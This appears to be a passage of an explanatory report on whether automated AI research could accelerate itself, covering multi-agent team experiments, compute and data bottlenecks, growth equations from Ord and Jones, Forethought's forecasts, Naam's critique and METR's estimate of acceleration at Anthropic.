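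The run also shows how one difficult part can delay the whole project. When the agents had finished nearly all the other work, the leader put about 750 of them on the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles's argument relies on. They split the work into 2,418 tasks, in up to ten levels, and finished it after 28.4 hours. Lean accepted the whole proof 18 minutes later.

If "dozens" meant 50 agents, the second run had 20 times as many and was about nine times as fast, which would put λ at 0.74. But the comparison is unfair to the first team, because the second team used a newer model and started with a list of 59 intermediate results to prove, plus 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved.

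The start-up Axiom Math used agents to formalise the Stacks Project, a reference work that mathematicians have been adding to since 2005. The agents turned its roughly 7,654 pages on algebra, geometry and number theory into about 16 million lines of Lean. Axiom gave the agents only a partial hierarchy. An Axiom employee told Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, that they found their own tasks and worked out which ones they could do in parallel.

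### Controlled comparisons

To find out what extra copies add, Anthropic varied the size of a team of Claude Opus 5.5 agents and kept everything else the same, according to Understanding AI's summary of the results. The largest gain came from increasing the team from one agent to ten. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. So beyond the first ten, extra agents mostly sped up the work rather than improving it.

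A team also uses more computing than one agent does, so a fair test gives both the same budget. Results of such tests conflict. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents in three different roles on 134 simulated household tasks. The team did no better on an equal budget, and even with two to three times the computing it only tied, at 73.9% each. *SwarmBench* (2026) gave one Claude Haiku 4.5 agent as much money as a team led by the same model and let it keep revising its work until the money ran out. The team still won on three of four tasks. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, also found that teams beat single agents with large budgets on some benchmarks, and they found one task that no single agent could complete. According to Understanding AI, teams helped most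 on long tasks where agents could check their progress as they worked. Short household tasks leave little work to divide among agents, which may explain part of the disagreement.

In Anthropic's August experiments, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 pieces of software. Agents working alone, each assigned its own place to search, found 21 with about a quarter of the tokens. But about half of the team's finds were in places the independent agents hadn't been told to search. In the places both searched, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

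Coordination was harder when the agents' work had to fit together. Anthropic gave each team of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of code changes that made it into the game fell steeply as the team grew, because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 worked extensively on shared files and still got most of its changes in. All the teams produced bad games.

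### Why mathematics suits large teams

A computer-checked proof is unusually easy to divide among agents. Each intermediate theorem has an exact statement, and an agent can use the theorem without reading its proof, or even before anyone has proved it. An agent working on step 50 therefore doesn't have to wait for another to finish step 49. If step 49 turns out to be false, the later work may be wasted, so it helped the Fermat team to check statements in advance. Lean accepts or rejects each proof automatically, so careless work does little harm beyond the resources it uses.

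Formalising a known proof is easier still, because people have already worked out which steps to take. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has a grant to do the same work by hand, thinks the Fermat result is informative about formalisation but not about mathematics. Navier–Stokes is better evidence that a large team can discover something, but the problem was precisely stated and needed no laboratory, and other people could check the answer.

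Some software has similar advantages. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for $20,000. A compiler turns source code into something a computer can run. Compiling the Linux operating system was a clear test of success, and the agents' compiler passed it.

Some parts of AI research, such as making a training program faster, have a clear score, but choosing a worthwhile question does not, and a researcher can't assume an experiment's outcome and carry on. Kirgis and colleagues tested the open-ended part by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the agents did the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers scored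 the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents' errors came largely from poor judgement, such as persisting with unpromising approaches and misjudging what was good enough to publish. More copies with the same judgement would probably repeat many of those errors.

Brown does not expect teams of agents to speed up AI research a hundredfold any time soon, but has not ruled out a factor of three. Trammell suggests measuring the effect by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time. This would show the group size at which extra agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

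## Research that needs experiments as well as researchers

A team of simulated researchers trying to train a language model more efficiently needs chips to run both the researchers and their experiments. If a laboratory with 1,000 chips gives 900 to the researchers, they will queue to run experiments on the other 100. If it gives 900 to experiments, it may have too few researchers to design them well and interpret the results.

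Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments, meaning any training that did not directly shape a released model, used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Final training runs used the other 10%. That balance may be changing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months, although Cunningham and colleagues found no public figure for the share itself.

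If progress depends on experiments, extra researchers will eventually have little left to do. How soon that happens depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with this production function:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

For AI research, the symbols mean:

- Y is the pace at which algorithms improve, with today's pace as 1.
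- K is experimental compute, with today's amount as 1.
- L is research labour, from people and AI together, with today's amount as 1.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. Starting from today's amounts, 1% more compute raises the pace by about α%.
- ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. It gives the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ).

If ρ is 1, labour can replace compute at a constant rate. If ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements: each is of limited use without more of the other. Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. With a negative ρ, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the formula leaves

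maximum pace = α^(1/ρ).

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −1, the maximum is 0.5^(−1) = 2, so an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could only double the pace. With ρ = −0.2, the maximum is 0.5^(−5) = 32. The table also shows the pace with 900 times today's labour, as in Forethought's starting scenario, and ignores coordination losses.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Pace with 900 times the labour | Ceiling |
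|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | None |

(At exactly 0 the formula becomes K^α × L^(1 − α), which keeps rising with labour, though more and more slowly.)

The formula also affects how a laboratory should divide its chips between running researchers and running experiments. Suppose ρ is −0.2 and a fully automated laboratory does best with half its chips on each. If it then becomes able to run 1,000 times as many researchers per chip, while each experiment still needs as much computing as before, it does best with about three quarters of its chips on experiments, because it now has plenty of labour and is short of experiments.

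Epoch AI researchers used this kind of reasoning to argue that progress in software alone would soon stall. They cited a 2014 study of American manufacturing by the economists Oberfield and Raval, which found an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Tom Davidson reconstructs the argument and disputes it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He gives economic estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to ceilings between about 2 and 100 times today's pace, but none of them comes from AI research.

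### What AI companies' budgets suggest

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies themselves. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, computing power and the rental price of chips. Computation became much cheaper relative to staff in those years. A company that could easily replace staff with computation would have responded by buying far more of it per employee. The relation they estimated is

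ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + a constant,

where H is the number of employees, w the wage and r the price of a unit of computation. They found that σ was 2.58. At that value, halving the price of computation relative to wages leads a company to use six times as much per employee. Labour and compute would then be good substitutes, with no ceiling.

But a useful experiment may have to grow as companies' best models grow, in which case units of computation may be the wrong thing to count. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version that counts experiments near the size of the company's largest models, a number they calculated by dividing research compute by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more large experiments.

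The two estimates conflict because they are based on different measures of the cost of compute. Compute took a growing share of these companies' research spending. Buyers spend a growing share on whichever input becomes more expensive if the inputs are complements, because they can't do without it, and on whichever becomes cheaper if the inputs are good substitutes. Computation became cheaper, which makes the trend look like substitution. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages, and by that measure the trend looks like complementarity.

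The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's research compute that year was nine times the compute of its final training runs, although the two estimates may draw the line between research and training differently. If the true ratio was different but constant, Whitfill and Wu's results would change little, but if it changed over the decade, their estimate based on large experiments could be badly distorted. Their method also assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of staff and compute, which is doubtful for firms that were hiring as fast as they could.

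Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham's team, which called these findings inconclusive in a 2026 paper. They suggested that a laboratory could randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to its teams and compare their progress. Using AI agents as the labour would make this cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

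### Why the ceiling may be higher in AI research

Davidson distrusts estimates from factories for several reasons. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could multiply labour by thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them faster or cleverer. Factories have little use for much more talented workers, but in a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher.

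Studies over longer periods also tend to find weaker bottlenecks. The economist Chad Jones suggests that firms using their existing methods can't make much use of a sudden influx of workers, but that they eventually develop methods that suit the larger workforce. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if they have to test the new methods with slow experiments.

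A more basic reply is that the number of experiments can grow even when the number of chips is fixed. An algorithm that needs half the computation lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If the same advance also halves the computation needed to run each simulated researcher, both K and L double. This doubles Y for any value of ρ, so the ceiling rises as the algorithms improve.

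This reply fails if only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, because the number of such experiments need not rise. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past decade, even though the world's capacity for these experiments has fallen because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. But research staffs grew rapidly over the same period, which could have made up for the loss. Fewer large experiments therefore need not slow progress, but this history doesn't establish how much a further increase in labour would help.

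Davidson also argues that AI researchers need only one route to progress that uses little compute. They might test ideas on small models, stop unpromising experiments early, or improve the prompts and tools around an existing model. The formula assumes that a shortage of one input holds back the whole process, whereas a laboratory can switch to methods that make use of plentiful labour. This is a good reason to expect a higher ceiling than in a factory, if at least one such route leads far enough.

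A commenter on Davidson's essay raised a different objection, that the formula fits the history of AI badly. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by a factor of about 100 million, and the labour by perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. The formula treats the inputs symmetrically, so with a strongly negative ρ it also limits what extra compute can do without extra labour. Labour should therefore be the severe bottleneck by now, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their money on compute as it gets cheaper, but they have been spending a growing share.

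The commenter also imagined a company whose staff think at a tenth of the speed of OpenAI's and are no better than its median employee. If such a company would also progress at about a tenth of the speed, it would be odd for the benefits of speed and talent to stop at exactly the level human researchers happen to have.

Davidson found the historical objection convincing against the simple formula, but less convincing if K counts large experiments, whose number has changed far less. In that version, the slow-thinking staff would have more compute than they could use, while real researchers constantly ask for more. The dispute therefore depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments, which is also the question that separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

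Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because a ceiling below 10, or even 30, times today's pace seems implausibly low. This guess rests on a judgement about what researchers could achieve rather than on a measurement, and it leaves a wide range. With 1,000 times the labour, the pace would be about 10 times today's if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times if it is 0. With 100,000 times the labour, it would be 20 times and 316 times. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware, despite compute bottlenecks.

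Whitfill and Cunningham, writing for METR (2026), also leave the question open. They list shortages of data, experiments, training compute, and compute for running AI researchers as reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### What five researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked how long a given number of years' normal progress would take in the scenario with 900 times the labour. The company would have extra chips to run the copies, so they would not take compute from experiments, and its other compute would keep growing at the usual rate.

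| Researcher | Normal progress and the time it would take | Speed-up | Gain from using smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 | More than from removing all bugs, which would give 1.5 to 2 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 | 10 times |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 in 3 or 4 | 10, then about 3 | "Massively speeds things up" |
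| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3, then 5 to 10 | 15% to 20% |

The last column refers to the experimental part of a project. The two researchers who expected most from smaller experiments also gave the highest estimates of speed-up for the first few years. Others doubted that results from small experiments would carry over to larger models. One noted that training a model on people's ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a lab that tested the idea only on small models might have discarded it.

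Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main limit, and one said that their company already had a backlog. Even so, the lowest estimates were well above the normal pace of progress. In the production function with α = 0.5, a speed-up of between 2 and 20 from 900 times the labour corresponds to a ρ between −1 and about −0.07. The interviews therefore don't support one side of the argument about ρ over the other. The sample is also small, and the interviewers knew all five people through professional contacts. Forethought thinks they probably represent researchers who expect fast progress.

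Their most useful disagreement was about how much better anyone could get at choosing experiments. One thought that near-perfect choices would be little better than a competent researcher's. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing better could matter a great deal.

### How well AI chooses experiments

Two and a half years later, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this skill in *TasteVal*. They gave models eight new research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The tested model designed each experiment and interpreted the results, but a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, which limited how much programming ability affected the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. The 24 human experts had the same coding agent and limits, but no AI help in designing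 experiments. The best human attempt on each problem set the standard.

The main measure is

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed ÷ compute the model needed to reach the same score.

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

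A multiplier of this kind increases K in the production function. At ρ = −0.2, getting 2.3 times as much from each experiment would raise the ceiling from 32 to about 74. Better researchers can therefore raise the ceiling, even though adding more researchers of the same quality cannot. But this multiplier applies to problems that fit on one chip, and the gain at a leading laboratory could be quite different.

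The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The models' final scores, measured against the experts' scores, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Newer models reach a good result much sooner, but the best result they find within the 40 hours is improving at the old rate.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas. Most tuned a known method or combined several, some changed part of one, and none contained an invented component. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so the result may partly reflect what anyone can do with 40 hours on one chip. The test therefore provides no evidence about finding an advance like the transformer.

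Clear scoring seems to have helped the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Opus 5.0 on four problems, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems the drop could be chance, and the experts never tried the problems with the scoring method hidden. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

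Two further trials tested more directly whether thinking can replace computation. When Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments, it needed about 28% less compute for the same result, but the confidence interval included no benefit. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, because a laboratory can skip an experiment if it can predict the result. Compared with guessing that the previous score would repeat, the best models removed about half of the avoidable error. On the current trend, models would remove 90% by about 2030.

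If the multiplier grew similarly at leading laboratories, it would strengthen the loop considerably. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI still falls short of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but they did not include the gains from choosing better experiments. On TasteVal, each additional point on their index of AI capabilities makes experimental compute about 15% more effective. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that adding this effect would put a fully automated laboratory over the threshold for most plausible values of the other quantities. Crossing it would be much less certain if a third of research spending still went to people.

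Choosing among ideas before seeing any results may be harder. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models propose follow-up experiments to seven recent papers and rank them. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments. AI auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. The models' top choices matched the auditors' favourite more often than random picks would, but Kanke could not show that they did better than the first experiment each model wrote down. TasteVal's models could learn from each result before choosing again, which may explain much of their success.

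### Data from outside the data centre

Even perfect use of chips would not give researchers all the facts they need. One of Forethought's interviewees pointed out that work on robots, protein folding and fusion reactors needs measurements from the physical world, which arrive far more slowly than AI researchers can think.

AI systems also need data to train on. In *A Stargate for Data*, the blogger willdepue estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text and expects training to use them up soon. Companies have turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well, but willdepue thinks they are running short of hard tasks too.

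A possible solution is synthetic data, which AI systems produce themselves. It works best where answers are easier to check than to find, as in mathematics, software and much of AI engineering. For example, a model can write and attempt a million mathematics problems, then train only on the solutions that pass a check.

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that a shortage of data won't stop AI from continuing to improve itself. Better algorithms get the same ability from less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment, so the amount needn't keep growing. Improving the data's quality is harder, because companies now rely largely on human experts for this and can't once AI surpasses them. AI would then have to create better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about a problem for a long time and training its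 successor on the result.

New methods would bring another difficulty. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of human-written explanations and programs. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and the AI may be worse at working with its own invention than with the method it replaced. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax". The argument that it would slow the loop without stopping its acceleration depends on the tax staying about the same at every step. If each new method were harder to explain and write example programs for than the last, the delay would grow.

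Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, is more sceptical. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) denies that automating AI research would be enough for superintelligence. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in Transformer, Reed argues that the data needed to automate the research itself is missing. Much of what researchers know about judging ideas, coordinating projects or running huge clusters exists only in their heads. Reed imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. Collecting the recordings would take months, the first attempt to learn from them would probably fail, and such delays could add several years.

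Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds reinforcement-learning tasks for leading AI developers, reports a similar limit in making training data. He told Transformer that human expertise is the main constraint, because there are only so many top specialists to hire. Synthetic data can't easily replace these specialists in messy fields, since a model that hasn't learned how a job works is unlikely to generate realistic examples of it.

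Davidson accepts that a data shortage could significantly delay the point at which AI can do AI research, because companies have abundant data on coding but little that demonstrates good research judgement. The disagreement is mainly about what happens after that point. People can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which proves that far more efficient learning is possible, and Davidson expects automated researchers to find a comparable method. AI could then learn other jobs from modest amounts of real data. If 1,000 people recorded themselves doing a job for four months, the AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from.

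A learning method can transfer between fields even when a trained model does not. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one method to learn both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. But both games have exact rules and an instant, correct score, so they are weak evidence that a method would transfer to a hospital or a factory. Reed doubts that automated researchers would be good at inventing new paradigms, and TasteVal found no invented components in the models' work. Davidson would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion. That estimate depends on AI finding the more efficient method early, and nobody has yet shown that it can.

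## Whether better algorithms can keep the loop going

If simulated researchers find a way to run on half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many of them. But the next halving will probably take more work, because they have already used up one of the easier improvements. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't.

### The growth equation

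Toby Ord combines the two effects in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starting from an equation that the economist Chad Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms, dA/dt is how fast it improves, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The parallelisation exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. The difficulty exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β were 0 and the number of researchers stayed the same, efficiency would grow by the same percentage every year. At β = 0.8, each doubling of efficiency cuts that growth rate by 43%.

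In Jones's model the researchers are people, and growth continues only while their number keeps rising. A laboratory that has automated its research instead has labour in proportion to its chips and their efficiency, L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β). With C fixed, the growth rate rises along with efficiency if λ is greater than β, and falls if β is greater than λ. (Other authors often write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ ÷ β.)

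Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. After efficiency doubles, the laboratory needs 2^(β ÷ λ), or about 1.6, times as much labour to keep growing at the same rate. It has twice as much, so growth speeds up. If β is instead 0.8, it needs about 2.5 times as much labour but still has only twice as much, so growth slows down.

The equation also implies that each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Each is about 13% shorter than the last if λ − β is 0.2, and about 15% longer if it is −0.2. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

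| λ − β | Second doubling | Sixth doubling | Eleventh doubling | Time for the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.4 months | 6 months | 3 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |

All three laboratories end up with algorithms about 1,000 times as efficient. They are hard to tell apart early on, when the second doubling takes ten months in one and fourteen in another.

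### What added chips do to a weak loop

A laboratory whose loop is slowing down can keep it going by adding chips. Suppose C grows at a steady rate g and β is greater than λ. The growth rate of efficiency contains the term C^λ, which rises at the rate λg. It also contains A^(λ − β), which falls at β − λ times the rate at which efficiency grows. The two effects balance when

growth rate of efficiency = λg ÷ (β − λ).

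Efficiency growth slows if it is above this rate and picks up if it is below it. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, efficiency eventually grows three times as fast as the stock of chips, so a laboratory that doubled its chips every year would eventually double its efficiency three times a year. In Jones's original equation, doubling the number of human researchers every year produces only 0.75 doublings of efficiency a year. A loop too weak to sustain itself can therefore still multiply the effect of outside investment, but progress starts to slow once the laboratory stops adding chips.

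If better AI also led to better chips or more factories, g would rise. Hadshar and colleagues therefore argue that AI progress could accelerate through chip technology and production even if the software loop were too weak on its own.

### The time for one trip round the loop

In the accelerating case, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years. Efficiency would pass every finite level before the end of that period, where the curve would have a vertical asymptote. This happens because the equation treats research as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to find the next. In practice, researchers have to design an improvement, test it and often train a new model before it can help them.

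Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. He proves that growth has a vertical asymptote only if the generation times add up to a finite total over infinitely many trips and the gains add up without limit.

If trips take a year, then half a year, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, they fail the first condition. Each is shorter than the last, but their total time grows without limit, so only a finite number can happen before any given date. Efficiency can't reach infinity in a finite number of trips, even if each one multiplies it by an enormous factor. But if each trip takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite time, and efficiency would reach infinity even if each trip added only the same small amount.

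Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If every trip round the loop takes a month but multiplies efficiency by more than the last one did, the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at a month. Growth is then faster than any exponential, but it has no asymptote. In the accelerating case above, the nineteenth doubling would take just under a month. If training a new model took at least that long, the equation would become unreliable at about that point, after efficiency had risen about 260,000-fold.

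The time each round of improvement takes varies widely. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An agent can take only seconds to rewrite the program that gives it tools and instructions. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if the rest stays the same.

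Ord finds it plausible that growth would go through three phases. It would first accelerate, as AI shortens the generation time from human speeds towards machine speeds. Once the generation time can't get any shorter, growth would settle at a fast but steady rate, and it would eventually flatten as the algorithms approach their limits. This could still be very disruptive. If automation only made existing progress ten times faster, people would have a year to adjust to a decade's worth of change.

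### Forethought's forecast

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* turns the growth equation into a forecast by estimating how quickly progress starts, whether it accelerates and how much room for improvement remains. The forecast is for a company that has fully automated its research and has 900 times the labour, with computing power held fixed. It measures progress in years at the recent pace of chip and software gains combined. It gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone will produce at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that they will produce at least ten.

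| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Possible further gain in efficiency | 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times | Not given |

Estimates of the speed-up come mostly from researchers' answers and simple economic models. In interviews for *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast scenario from 2025, researchers said that with a tenth of the computing power they would progress 40% more slowly. *AI 2027* uses this and other assumptions to calculate a 21-fold speed-up.

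The evidence for r is historical. If research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles divided by the number of times effort doubles over the same period. Eth and Davidson (2025) used such evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to argue that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, but the evidence is very imprecise. Epoch AI's plausible range for yearly efficiency gains is twofold to fiftyfold, or 1 to 5.6 doublings. That uncertainty alone could change r by a factor of more than five, enough to move it from one side of 1 to the other.

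The need for experiments also makes acceleration harder. Forethought's model gives labour a weight w and experimental compute a weight of 1 − w, so acceleration requires β to be below λ × w rather than λ. If λ = 0.6 and w = 0.5, β must be below 0.3. Forethought adjusts its estimate of r for this, and for the possibility that AI researchers will become smarter as well as more numerous. Its model lets labour replace compute more easily than the models with a fixed ceiling do, so it could still underestimate how much experiments limit acceleration.

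The distance to the limits is the least certain input. Forethought estimates that algorithms could become about 10,000 times as efficient before they matched human learning. It adds a further factor of between 100 and a trillion for improvements on human learning, such as better data and better learning methods, but says this part involves a fair amount of guesswork. It also notes that the writers Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a single tenfold gain.

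Forethought puts the chance that progress will accelerate after the initial speed-up at about 60%. This follows from the range for r, because the model treats equal ratios within that range as equally likely. With a range from 0.3 to 3, the chance would have been just under half.

At the median r, acceleration also matters less than the headline suggests. The model lowers r by a fixed amount with each doubling until r reaches zero at the limit of efficiency. Starting from 1.2, r falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress then stops accelerating. If the limit is a gain of 10¹⁰, or about 33 doublings, this happens after only five or six. With λ × w at 0.3, the fastest doubling would take only about a tenth less time than the first.

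Even a loop too weak to sustain itself can produce three years of software progress in one, mostly because of the initial speed-up. Forethought assumes that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up would cut the first doubling to about 11 days. If each later doubling took 15% longer than the last, there would still be over 12 in the first year, compared with the usual four.

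### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates from the data available in September that the self-improvement loop would need to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. If the loop's strength is equal to r, this puts r between 0.1 and 0.2, well below Forethought's lowest value. Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 9% and 15% imply that the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times as strong. The three estimates don't measure quite the same thing, since Forethought's describes research after full automation and Cunningham and colleagues' describes the help engineers get now.

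Naam argues, in part, that AI still does little research by itself. Even on OpenAI tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without human help only 86% of the time, and July's results were about the same as those for January to July overall. In Anthropic's data, AI either worked with people or took the lead on more than 90% of research tasks, but it completed none autonomously. This is good evidence that the loop still depends on people, but weaker evidence about whether it would sustain itself without them, because the growth equation applies only once AI supplies nearly all the labour.

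Naam also argues that research has diminishing returns and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, describes similar work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They found that each unit of AI progress has been getting more expensive, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

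β is greater than 0 if ideas get harder to find, but the loop slows down only if β is greater than λ, or greater than λ × w if progress also depends on experiments. At any positive β, the equation predicts that human research needs an ever-larger workforce to keep a steady pace. Under automation, the workforce grows as the algorithms improve. Determining whether the loop would slow down therefore requires an estimate of how many more researchers each doubling has needed, not just the observation that progress has needed exponentially more.

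Ord's paper came out a month before Naam's essay and doesn't discuss it, but its results limit what curves fitted to past progress can establish. Returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless the shape of the curve beyond the data is known. Weak returns now are evidence against an explosion, but returns could improve later, for example when AI takes over the last tasks people do.

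The other result is that the shape of a progress curve depends on the scale. Suppose a model's score on a capabilities index rises by five points every year. By a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that Naam uses, five points correspond to about a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the same progress is linear on the index but exponential in time horizon. A curve that seems to show diminishing returns on the index may not show them in time horizon, and it is often unclear which scale measures research ability better. Ord's point applies equally to curves that seem to show an explosion.

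Naam's claim that progress showed no sign of accelerating also depended on which models were public. Six weeks later, an outside team published an estimate that included unreleased models.

### How much AI has sped up Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside study so far of a working self-improvement loop. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

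The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case the figure of 1.4 may be misleading.

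Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the data from public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old pace. The newer, unreleased models make that explanation much less likely. Including them also raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic had reported shortly before.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast.

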